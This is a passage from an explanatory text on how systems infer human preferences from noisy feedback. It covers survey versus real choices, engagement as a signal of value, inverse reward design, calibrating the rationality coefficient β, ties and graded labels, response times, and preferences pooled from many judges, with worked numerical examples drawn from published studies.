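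Because the overall scale is again arbitrary, the analyst fixes one coefficient at 1 and estimates the other. Suppose one option is worth 1 point more than another, with β = 2 in the survey and β = 1 in real life. People then pick the better option 88 percent of the time in the survey and 73 percent of the time in real life. An analyst who assumes β = 1 for both will conclude that the better option is worth 2 points more to people answering surveys but only 1 point more to people making trips.

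Hensher and Louviere, in *A Comparison of Elasticities*, used this approach to study commuting in Australian cities. Their survey offered a car without a toll, a car on a toll road, a bus or busway, and a train or light rail. The data on real trips contained no busways or light rail. In their standard joint model, the scales for the survey options were between 0.40 and 0.56, with the scale for real trips fixed at 1. Choices on real trips therefore followed the modeled values about twice as closely as survey choices did.

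A separate scale can only correct for differences in noise. It multiplies every weight by the same number, so the ratio between two weights should be the same in both sources. When Hensher and Louviere fitted each source alone, the ratios disagreed:

| Cost of one minute, in dollars | Survey | Real trips |
|---|---|---|
| Riding public transport | 0.137 | 0.020 |
| Getting to and from the stop | 0.053 | 0.125 |

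In the survey, people minded riding time more than walking time, while their real trips suggest the reverse. The weight on riding time in real trips was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the reversal may be partly due to chance. But no choice of β could produce the reversal, and the joint model still imposes the same weights on both sources. Comparing the ratio of the riding and walking weights between the two sources is an easy check to make before pooling the data.

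Error can also differ between options within a source. If all options are assumed to have equal error, the survey data imply that a 1 percent rise in fuel cost reduces solo driving by 0.75 percent. When Hensher and Louviere pooled the sources and let the error vary by option, the estimate was 0.47 percent. They suggest this may explain why forecasts often predict more switching between cars and public transport than occurs. In *Combining RP and SP data*, Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007) warn of biases in the usual shortcut for fitting the scales and contrast it with a model that also accounts for several answers coming from the same person.

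### When answers err in one direction

People often say they would pay more for something than they do pay when the money is real. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and a lower β cannot represent it. Suppose a rail pass is worth 1 point less to people than keeping their money. At β = 1, 27 percent buy it, but 73 percent say in a survey that they would. Lowering β for the survey moves the predicted share up toward 50 percent and never past it. The likelihood needs a separate bias term b:

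P(says yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_s [v + b]))

With v = −1, b = 2 and β_s = 1, this gives 73 percent. The analyst can estimate only the sum v + b from the survey and needs data on some real purchases to separate the two. If b is the same for every product, it cancels when people choose between two products that both cost money. A survey can then be a good guide to which pass people prefer, even if it poorly predicts whether they would buy one.

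The size of the bias in survey answers varies. Surveys about visits to wetlands have disagreed with people's actual visits, while a comparison for organic food found similar willingness to pay in survey answers and actual choices. Answers deserve less trust when the respondent has never faced such a decision, finds the scenario hard to picture, or could gain by exaggerating. For example, a resident who wants a new station has a reason to overstate how often they would use it if someone else is paying.

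### Choices made on impulse

Everyday choices have real consequences, but people often make them without much thought. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips at a party. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest may hope someone takes it away.

The model treats a person scrolling through a feed as two decision-makers, an impulsive one and a considered one. After each item, the impulsive one moves on to the next with probability p, whatever the considered one wants. Otherwise the considered one decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each item until it loses interest, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. Each item also takes time that would be worth W if spent on something else.

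The person first views 1/(1 − q) items on average with interest, then another p/(1 − p) on impulse:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the person = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second quantity is negative, the person stays off the platform. The table shows four feeds with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
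| Holds interest longer | 0.889 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As tempting as the person will accept | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

A company that measures only session length can't tell the second feed from the third. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p varies, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the person with no net value. If the feed becomes any more tempting, the person quits and engagement drops straight from its peak to zero.

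Temptation isn't always harmful in this model. If more tempting items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p, the person's value rises until p reaches 0.55 and then falls. Session length keeps growing until p is about 0.90, where the value is zero again. The company is trying to make people happy, but it fails because its likelihood treats every extra minute as a considered choice.

The model is a reason to give more weight to the decision to open an app than to the decision to keep scrolling, because the person's considered side decides whether to open it. This reasoning holds only if people accurately predict how long they will stay, which the paper does not test on data. Kleinberg and colleagues also choose to count the considered wishes as the person's real ones, a value judgment that data on scrolling cannot settle.

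### Clicks as noisy signs of a hidden value

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats whether a person values an item as a hidden yes-or-no variable that affects everything they do with it. Clicks, replies and viewing time are then stronger or weaker evidence that the person values the item. To define the hidden variable, the designer picks one action, called the anchor, whose relation to value seems clear. For Twitter notifications, Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

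The anchor reveals how often people do other things with notifications they don't value. Suppose everyone who replies has clicked first, and that after a click, only value affects whether a person presses the button. Then

P(not valued | reply) = P(button | reply) / P(button | click, not valued)

If people press the button on 1 percent of the notifications they reply to, and on 10 percent of those they click but don't value, then 10 percent of their replies are to notifications they don't value. The probability that they value a notification they reply to is therefore 0.9.

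The result depends on how the designer assumes actions are linked. People often need to open a notification before they know that they don't want it, so they press the button more often after a click. If the designer ignores this and uses the button-press rate for all unwanted notifications, say 2 percent, the same replies appear to be unwanted half the time. A first version of the Twitter model had a similar problem. It gave each notification a starting probability of 0.5 of being valued, then lowered this to 0.316 after a click. With the missing link added, the model gave 0.652 for a click, 0.772 for watching a video and 0.932 for a reply.

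These figures rest on some rough assumptions. The denominator above isn't directly observable, so the researchers estimated it using two sets of past notifications. They assumed people valued none of the notifications sent at random and half of those an algorithm chose. They judged the model by whether its results looked sensible and did not compare them with people's own reports. The figure for replies is a reason for caution, because people also reply to things that make them angry, and an angry person may never press the button.

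Choosing an anchor requires separate research. The researchers decided against the "favorite" button because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. A designer who wants to use thumbs-up clicks on a chatbot's answers should likewise check whether people click for reasons other than approving of the answer.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with people's own reports. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each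 one. The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking relative to the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings toward political opponents | −0.17 |

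Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. With a likelihood that treats time as a sign of value, an AI would infer that users preferred that ranking for political tweets too, although users said they wanted those tweets less. Giving clicks and viewing time a lower β would make the inference more cautious, but it would still be wrong about political tweets. As with hypothetical bias, the likelihood needs a bias term, which in this case has to depend on the kind of content.

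The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person said they wanted. The new top ten contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. If a designer wants people to hear opposing views, replacing clicks with survey answers may mean they hear fewer.

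The re-ranking used a small pool of tweets, about half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking. A larger pool might have included polite tweets from the other side that people would welcome. Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They rated every tweet in turn, whereas someone using Twitter can scroll past most of them. The study shows that the two sources give different results for political content, but it has no third measure to show which is closer to what people value.

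### A written objective as evidence about the intended one

A person who writes down a goal for a machine usually has particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward function as evidence about the intended one, and only in the situations its author considered. Their likelihood is

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × average intended reward of the behavior that the written reward produces in those situations)

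In the choice-set recipe, the options are all the reward functions the author could have written, and each stands for the behavior it would produce.

Suppose an engineer is programming a delivery robot and tests it in a yard with two routes, a dirt path that takes four steps and a lawn that takes two. The robot loses 1 point per step. If the engineer wants to protect the grass, the robot loses another 2 points for each of the two lawn squares, so the dirt path scores −4 and the lawn −6. If not, the dirt path still scores −4, but the lawn scores −2. The engineer could also assign a value of −10, 0 or +10 to crossing lava, but the yard has no lava. The engineer writes a reward that penalizes grass and gives lava a value of 0.

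There are six possible written rewards. The three that penalize grass send the robot along the dirt path, and the other three send it across the lawn. With β = 1, the probability of the engineer's choice is

- exp(−4) / [3 exp(−4) + 3 exp(−6)] = 0.294 if the grass matters
- exp(−4) / [3 exp(−4) + 3 exp(−2)] = 0.040 if it does not.

With equal priors, the robot's belief that the grass matters rises from 0.5 to 0.881. The intended value of lava appears in neither formula, so each of its three possible values keeps its prior probability of one third. A robot that takes the written reward literally would be certain that lava is harmless.

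Suppose the robot reaches a place where a two-step shortcut crosses lava and the safe route takes four steps. The shortcut could earn −12, −2 or 8, which averages −2, and the safe route earns −4, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. Uncertainty makes the robot careful only if it also plans for that uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan for the worst plausible reward, so it compares −12 with −4 and takes the safe route.

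They tested this in simulated grids with lava that the designer had not anticipated. Their robots entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the designer had given them no feature for recognizing lava. All the robots did worse when the designer wrote the reward in terms of a classifier's labels, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

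Planning for the worst case has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer about such cases will be important. They also assume that designers make random errors, whereas a real designer might forget the same kind of hazard every time. No human designers took part in their experiments.

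The method requires a record of the situations in which the designer tested the objective, and developers may not keep one. It also requires the set of rewards that the designer could have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that this set need not match the set of rewards the designer might intend, which matters when the designer wants something that the available features can't express. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes rewards easier to write by letting designers write a separate one for each environment. The system then treats each reward as a separate piece of evidence and looks for an intended reward that explains them all.

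### Reading people literally or as teachers

People behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. Suppose a robot has to infer whether it may cross a lawn, and a person shows it a route along the pavement. Someone just walking to the goal might take the pavement half the time if the grass is fine to walk on, and always if it isn't. Someone teaching the robot that the grass is fine would walk on it. With a prior of 0.5 that the grass is fine, a robot that assumes the person is just walking to the goal lowers its belief to one third, while a robot that assumes the person is teaching lowers it to zero.

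In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared two mistakes a robot can make: reading a teacher literally, as if the person weren't teaching, and reading someone who isn't teaching as a teacher. They proved that the second mistake is never better than the first if two conditions hold. The first is that people who teach do at least as well with a literal robot as people who don't. The second is that the robot makes the best use of whichever reading it adopts, so with someone who isn't teaching, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects a teacher.

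They then tested both readings on demonstrations from 60 people in grid worlds. The tiles came in three colors, and each color could either be safe or lose the player 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. In half the conditions, people were paid only for their own points. In the other half, they knew a learner would see their demonstration and also earned a bonus for the learner's points. The robot was counted as correct if it gave the true reward function the highest probability.

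As the proof predicts, assuming that people were teaching when they were not gave worse results than the opposite mistake. More surprisingly, the literal model did at least as well as the teaching model even when people were trying to teach. Part of the reason is that the teaching model described only 70 percent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. But in simulations with that mix of people, the robot that assumed teaching still did better than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

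A mixture of the two models predicted the would-be teachers' actions much better than either model alone, but it did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can gain accuracy by predicting common actions that reveal the reward anyway, while getting worse at predicting the few ambiguous actions on which the inference depends. Their results favor the literal reading as a default when a designer doesn't know whether people are teaching. The results come from one task and one model of teaching, so a designer with a better-tested model may have reason to choose differently.

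### Learning from written critiques

A written critique can supply the reason that a comparison leaves out. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human critiques to train a language model that judges pairs of answers by writing its own critique and then picking one. Developers usually reward such a model only for making the same pick as a person, and with two options it can often do so for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique failed to match the human one 26 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for one smaller model.

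Wang and colleagues therefore add a bonus for giving the same reasons as the person. Another AI model extracts the main points from both critiques and measures how far they overlap. The judge's reward is

- 0 if it picks the wrong answer
- 1 if it picks the right answer for different reasons
- 1 + λ if it picks the right answer and the overlap score exceeds 0.5.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Most comparison data come without human critiques, so the researchers also train a second model to predict the bonus in those cases, and they keep updating it as the judge changes.

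The bonus improved the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven benchmarks. Average accuracy without it was 61.6 percent. The paper reports 64.8 percent with it, but the seven scores in its table average 63.4 percent, so the gain is probably closer to two points than three. The researchers also used each judge to train a chatbot, and four AI models compared the two chatbots' answers. On average, they preferred the chatbot trained with the new judge 52 percent of the time and the other 39 percent, and the rest were ties.

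This method has no explicit likelihood for what people write. By rewarding overlap, it in effect assumes that a critique gives the person's real reasons and omits no important ones. An annotator who prefers an answer because it is flattering may instead praise its clarity, and the judge would get the bonus for praising clarity too. To test for this, a designer could write pairs of answers that differ only in the quality the annotator cited, such as clarity, and check whether the annotator chooses the answer with more of it.

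## Setting the amount and form of human error

Every likelihood built on the Boltzmann rule needs a value for β, and designers often choose one without using data. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback.

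In the living room example, a larger β makes the same choices stronger evidence that the rug matters to the person. Suppose they take the detour A twice and the direct walk B once. A is one point better than B if the rug matters to them and one point worse if it doesn't. Each A therefore multiplies the odds that the rug matters by exp(β), and each B divides them by the same amount. If the belief that the rug matters starts at 0.5, the three choices bring the odds to exp(β), which raises the belief to 0.731 at β = 1 and to 0.993 at β = 5.

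One extra detour makes the second system almost certain, because it assumes β = 5, where people pick the worse path less than once in a hundred walks. But this person took both paths in just three walks, so they must have picked the worse one at least once. The three walks are about 30 times as probable at β = 1 as at β = 5, but a system with a fixed β doesn't compare the two values.

### When the scale of reward matters

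The Boltzmann rule depends on β and the rewards only through their product, so a system can often set β to 1 and learn rewards that are already multiplied by β. This causes no problems if the system learns from one kind of evidence, uses no prior and then maximizes the reward, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behavior is best.

Combining sources changes this. Suppose people compare two paths on a screen, where one path crosses one more rug square than the other, and they prefer the path with less rug 88 percent of the time. When they walk, they choose between paths that differ by one step and take the shorter one 73 percent of the time. The log odds are about 2 and 1. If β is 1 in both settings, a rug square is as bad as two steps, so the detour, which adds two steps and avoids two rug squares, is better than the direct path. But people may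 be more careful at the screen. If β is 4 there and 1 when they walk, a rug square is only as bad as half a step, and the direct path is better. For this reason, transport economists estimate a separate scale for each source.

A prior also fixes the scale, because it is a belief about how large rewards are. In the A, A, B example, the gap was one point under both hypotheses, so β affected the conclusion.

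The scale of the learned reward also matters if the machine weighs that reward against something else. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a machine that maximizes reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, like the maximum causal entropy planner. If the person's coefficient is β* and the system assumes β, the system learns the true reward multiplied by β*/β. For moderate errors, the resulting loss is at most proportional to (β*/β − 1)², a factor that more demonstrations do not reduce. This factor is 0.01 for a ratio of 1.1 and 0.09 for a ratio of 1.3.

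### Fitting β on tasks with a known reward

It is hard to estimate β and the reward from the same few choices. If we know that the rug matters, the choices A, A, B are most likely when the person picks the better path two thirds of the time, which gives β = 0.69. If we don't know, we average over both hypotheses, and the probability of A, A, B becomes p(1 − p)/2, where p is the chance of picking the better path. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the best fit is someone who chooses at random.

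Ghosal and colleagues avoid the problem with a separate calibration phase. They give the person a known reward function, ask for feedback that follows it, and find the β that makes this feedback most probable. For each choice c, the quantity to maximize is

β r(c) − log Σ exp(β r(c′))

They tested the method on 10-by-10 grids with tiles in four colors, where the reward function gave each color a value. They fixed the overall size of the reward so that rescaling it could not compensate for errors in β. Simulated people gave five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, and then five more for a reward the system had to infer. The estimates of β were off by about 0.05 on average, whether the feedback was demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop a robot.

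When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1, fitting β reduced performance much less than assuming β = 1 did, and it worked about as well as knowing the true value. When people were less noisy than β = 1, assuming β = 1 reduced performance only slightly.

### Why overestimating β is usually worse

As the example of the short-sighted walker on the grid showed, a system that assumes a high β can rule out the true reward after a single choice. In general, if a choice falls g points short of the best option, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−βg). A system that assumes a low β keeps considering several rewards.

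Setting β too low can favor a false reward even when the person makes no mistakes, because consistent choices then look like evidence of very strong preferences. Suppose option A is worth 1 point more than option B under the true reward and 10 points more under a false one. An error-free person picks A. At β = 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 0.731 and the false one gives it almost 1, so the false reward fits better. At a very high β, the two fit almost equally well. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β is safe for an error-free person because the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any β, but their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule.

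In their simulations, when the assumed β was too low, the system still behaved well, but the values it gave the four colors were further from the true ones. These errors could matter in a new task that trades the colors off differently. Their advice to err on the low side is therefore safest when the machine will use the reward in the same task where it learned it.

### Errors with a direction

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with three of the planning faults that Chan and colleagues had studied: short-sighted discounting, attention to peaks (extremal bias), and optimism or pessimism. Each simulated person applied the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 to the values that their faulty planning produced.

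Fitting β reduced the performance loss when demonstrations came from short-sighted people or from people who attended to peaks. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behavior and 1 is random behavior, the loss for a person with both faults was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the faults. Fitting β made no difference for optimists.

A fitted β can approximate a bias only if the bias resembles the same amount of noise in each task. The best-fitting β hardly changed from one reward function to another for short-sighted people, but it changed a lot for optimists, so a value that suited the calibration tasks did not suit the next one. At some extreme settings, no reward reproduced the optimists' behavior well.

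A close and stable fit was not enough to identify the right reward either. When people discounted so steeply that each step reduced a reward to a tenth of its value, the Boltzmann rule matched their behavior well with a nearly constant β, but many different rewards matched that behavior about equally well.

### A study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. The researchers made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps per second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the player didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, people had unlimited time, a drawing of both paths and a count of the steps on each color.

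The researchers inferred each of the five reward functions as if it were unknown, using a β fitted on the other four. For demonstrations, the fitted β improved on the default of 1 (p = 0.02). The improvement was clearer when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). For comparisons, fitting β made no detectable difference (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost without error.

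The study is small, and its 35 trials are not independent because each person contributed five. The conditions also favored the method, because the interface was deliberately awkward and the default value was badly wrong for it. Calibration depends on people adopting a reward that someone else gives them, and they may be more or less careful when pursuing their own wishes. Ghosal and colleagues say that how to obtain β in practice is an open question.

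### Choosing which kind of feedback to ask for

Ghosal and colleagues found that whether demonstrations or comparisons are more informative depends on β. Demonstrations can be more informative because the person chooses from so many options. But when people's choices are very noisy, a well-chosen comparison provides more information, even if β is the same for both kinds of feedback.

A simplified version of an example from their appendix shows why. Suppose a person wants a room to be brighter, dimmer, louder or quieter, and the AI considers all four equally likely. The room has 20 settings. Four of them each make one of these changes, and the other 16 affect neither light nor sound. The change the person wants is worth 1 point, its opposite is worth −1, and everything else is worth 0. In a demonstration, the person picks any of the 20 settings, while in a comparison they pick between brighter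 and dimmer. The table gives the average information the AI gains. Learning for certain which change the person wants would provide 2 bits.

| β | Demonstration (bits) | Comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 0.50 |

At β = 0.5, a person giving a demonstration usually picks one of the 16 irrelevant settings. The comparison leaves these out, so the answer is more likely to reflect what the person wants. At β = 5, the person usually demonstrates the right change, but the comparison reveals nothing about someone who cares only about sound.

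A wrong β can thus lead a system to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, the true values of β were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot, while the default was 1 for all three. Correct values mattered more for choosing what to ask than for interpreting the answers. Using too low a β for comparisons did little harm when interpreting them, but it distorted the choice of questions. When the default was 10, which overstated the reliability of every type of feedback, correct values became more important for interpreting the answers. A fixed routine, such as collecting demonstrations first and refining with comparisons, will not suit every group of people.

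### Options that are nearly the same

Even with the right β, the Boltzmann rule can get the pattern of errors wrong. If a traveler can take a car or either of two identical buses, all equally good, the rule assigns each a probability of one third, but one half for the car and one quarter for each bus is more plausible. The problem is worse for demonstrations, because almost any path has countless other paths that differ from it by a few centimeters.

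Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, repair the rule by dividing each option's weight by the number of similar options:

P(path) ∝ exp(β r(path)) / Σ s(path, path′)

The sum runs over all paths, including the path itself. The similarity s is highest when two paths have identical features and falls along a bell curve as their features move apart. If we scale it so that identical options have a similarity of 1, the car has a total of 1 and each bus has a total of 2. The weights are then 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which gives the car a plausible probability of 1/2. If the buses were only half similar, each would have a total of 1.5, and the car's probability would be 0.43.

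The designer also has to set the width of the bell curve. Bobu and colleagues choose the width that makes the sampled paths most probable. A designer who uses this method should leave each path out of its own total when fitting the width. Otherwise the best-fitting width is always zero, and the formula turns back into the Boltzmann rule.

An online experiment tested the new model with 77 people. One group saw a grid with two equally short paths around an obstacle, and 47.5 percent of them went left. A second group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, similar to the first. Given the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23 percent of the second group would go left, and the new model predicts 47.5 percent. The actual figure was 41 percent. This is clearly inconsistent with the Boltzmann rule, but the second group had only 37 people, so the result does little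 to show that the new model is exactly right. People also favored one of the three paths on the right, which neither model predicts.

An AI that uses the Boltzmann rule learns too little about a person's values from a demonstration that has many similar alternatives, and too much from one that has few. Bobu and colleagues compared the rule with a new model in simulations, and each model inferred rewards best when the simulated people behaved as it assumed. With single demonstrations on a real robot arm, the new model's conclusions depended less on which alternative paths the researchers had sampled, at least when the samples were small. When the researchers pooled demonstrations from 12 people, the Boltzmann rule gave more consistent results, but they could not tell which model's results were more accurate.

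The repair also depends on features that capture which options people regard as similar. A commuter would treat a red bus and a blue bus as duplicates, but a child who loves red buses would not.

Near-duplicates can distort chatbot training too, although each comparison has only two options. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that adding near-copies of existing answers to the data changes the reward function that standard fitting produces. If no reward function reproduces all the judgments, the fit is a compromise, and the copies give some judgments more weight. The paper proposes reducing the weight of near-copies. In an experiment with language models as annotators, adding copies changed the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

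### Ties and graded answers

A forced choice between two equally good answers produces a random label. Many interfaces therefore allow a tie, and the likelihood then needs a probability for it. A common approach is to assume that people report a preference only if the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold κ:

P(A better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β gap − κ]))

P(B better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[−β gap − κ]))

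The remaining probability goes to a tie. With β = 1 and κ = 1, people call two equal answers a tie 46 percent of the time. If A is 2 points better, they prefer A 73 percent of the time, prefer B 5 percent of the time and report a tie 22 percent of the time. If a developer fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the judgments from the second case, discarding the ties gives an estimated gap of 2.7 instead of 2, while splitting them evenly between A and B gives 1.7.

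*TODO* (2024) reports that a chatbot training method with a tie-aware model consistently outperformed DPO, a standard method that uses only wins and losses. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also found benefits from modeling ties, but notes that it had no real dataset with human-labeled ties.

People also report ties for different reasons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four buttons on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two AI models' answers: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. A reward gap near zero fits either of the last two, so a likelihood that uses only the gap loses the information that both answers were poor. A designer could keep that information by treating "both are bad" as choosing a third option, rejecting the pair, which has its own fixed reward.

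Draws also depend on the question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined 3,000 such contests, using GPT-4.1 to rate each question's difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. A draw on an easy question may mean that both answers are correct, which is poor evidence that the two models are equally capable.

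Graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" add information about the size of the gap between two options. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models these labels with ordinal regression, which extends the tie model with more thresholds. If people say "significantly better" when the perceived difference exceeds 3, they will use this label for A 27 percent of the time when the gap is 2 and 73 percent of the time when it is 4. In a forced choice they would pick A 88 and 98 percent of the time, so the graded label distinguishes the two gaps much better.

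*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) instead gives each label a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for "same", and assumes that the labels are right on average. If 80 percent of people would prefer A, the labels should average 0.8 in A's favor. This assumption fails if annotators avoid the extreme labels. Ordinal regression can allow for that habit by moving the thresholds, but only if the annotators share it.

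*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the uncertainty as a property of the answer instead of the judge. Each answer has a probability for every rating on a scale, and the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is the chance that A's rating is higher. An answer that is hard to rate can have a wide spread while a clearly good one has a narrow spread, which a single β cannot represent. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every answer's uncertainty has the same particular shape. The method can also use labels of good, normal or bad for individual answers. These labels anchor the scale but raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 points.

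### What response times add

When someone picks A almost every time, choices no longer show whether A is a little better or far better. How quickly the person decides may help. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for one option builds up with random noise until it reaches a barrier a. The average speed of the buildup is the gap in value. The model gives

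P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a × gap))

average decision time = (a / gap) × tanh(a × gap)

where tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows. The first line is the Bradley–Terry model, with 2a in the role of β. The table uses arbitrary units of time.

| Gap | Barrier a | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.33 |
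| 6 | 1 | Almost 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.881 | 3.05 |

People choose almost the same way whether the gap in value between two options is 3 or 6, but they decide in half the time when it is 6. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times helped the system find a person's favorite option. The benefit came mainly from choices where the person had a strong preference.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the idea to training reward models. They prove that the error in a linear reward learned from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward, but only polynomially if the system also uses response times. Their training method also limits the error caused by a poor estimate of the average decision time. But if the designer doesn't know a, the method recovers only the gap divided by a, so a cautious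 person with a = 2 appears to care half as much as someone with a = 1.

As the last row of the table shows, response times are hard to interpret in practice. A slow decision can come from a weak preference, a careful person or, with written answers, a long text. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of response times within a group of similar judgments, such as those by one annotator. It fits rewards so that faster judgments in a group tend to have larger gaps between the two options' rewards. A group with a single judgment gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can include data without response times.

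In tests with simulated choices and times, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61 to 83 percent of the data. The language model tests used agreement between annotators in place of response times, so they do not show how well real response times would work. Grouping by annotator also doesn't help when one person's speed changes for reasons unrelated to the strength of their preferences. A tired annotator who starts clicking at random will produce fast judgments, and the model will treat them as strong preferences.

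## Handling judgments pooled from many people

Most preference datasets combine the answers of many judges, but the Bradley–Terry model that developers fit to them describes one person who makes random errors. If the judges want different things, the model treats their disagreement as random error.

### One reward fitted to two groups

Suppose 51 percent of judges rank three answers A over B over C, and the other 49 percent rank them B over C over A. Nobody makes mistakes, and all three pairs appear equally often in the data. With the reward of A set to 0, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C.

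| Comparison | Share in the data | Share under the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| A over C | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A chatbot trained to maximize this reward gives answer B, although a majority ranks A first. More data would not help, because the shares in the table are already exact.

Maximum-likelihood fitting stops when no change to any option's reward improves the fit. For each option a, that happens when

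Σ P(a over c) under the fitted reward = Σ P(a over c) in the data

where the sum runs over every other option c. The fit thus reproduces each option's total share of wins, but not the separate comparisons. The totals are 1.02 for A, 1.49 for B and 0.49 for C. An option with a larger total needs a higher reward, so B comes first.

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by their average share of wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry fit always produces this ranking when data is unlimited and pairs are chosen uniformly at random. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Here, A is such an option.

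B may still be the better choice, because every judge ranks it first or second, while 49 percent rank A last. To decide, a designer would need to know how strongly each group feels, which error-free comparisons don't show.

### What the pooled reward leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, the instructions the judge followed, or the day of the week.

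In one example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. Suppose mentioning a grant for low-income students lowers an answer's value by 1 point for 80 percent of users, because it wastes their time, and raises it by 20 points for the rest. Mentioning the grant raises the average value by 3.2 points, but 80 percent of users prefer the answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

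No fitting method can always determine from pooled comparisons which option has the higher average value. Suppose every judge values option A at 0, while half value option B at 3 and half at −1, so B averages 1. If B's values were instead 1 and −3, it would average −1. Half the judges prefer B in both cases, so the comparisons would be the same, although B has the higher average only in the first.

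*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the fitted ranking also depends on how often the developer asks about each answer. In the 51–49 example, suppose the developer draws both answers in each pair at random, with A and B equally common. B comes first if C makes up more than 2 percent of the draws, and A comes first if C makes up less. Developers usually draw the answers from a language model, so how often the model produces each answer can determine which one ranks first, even with unlimited data.

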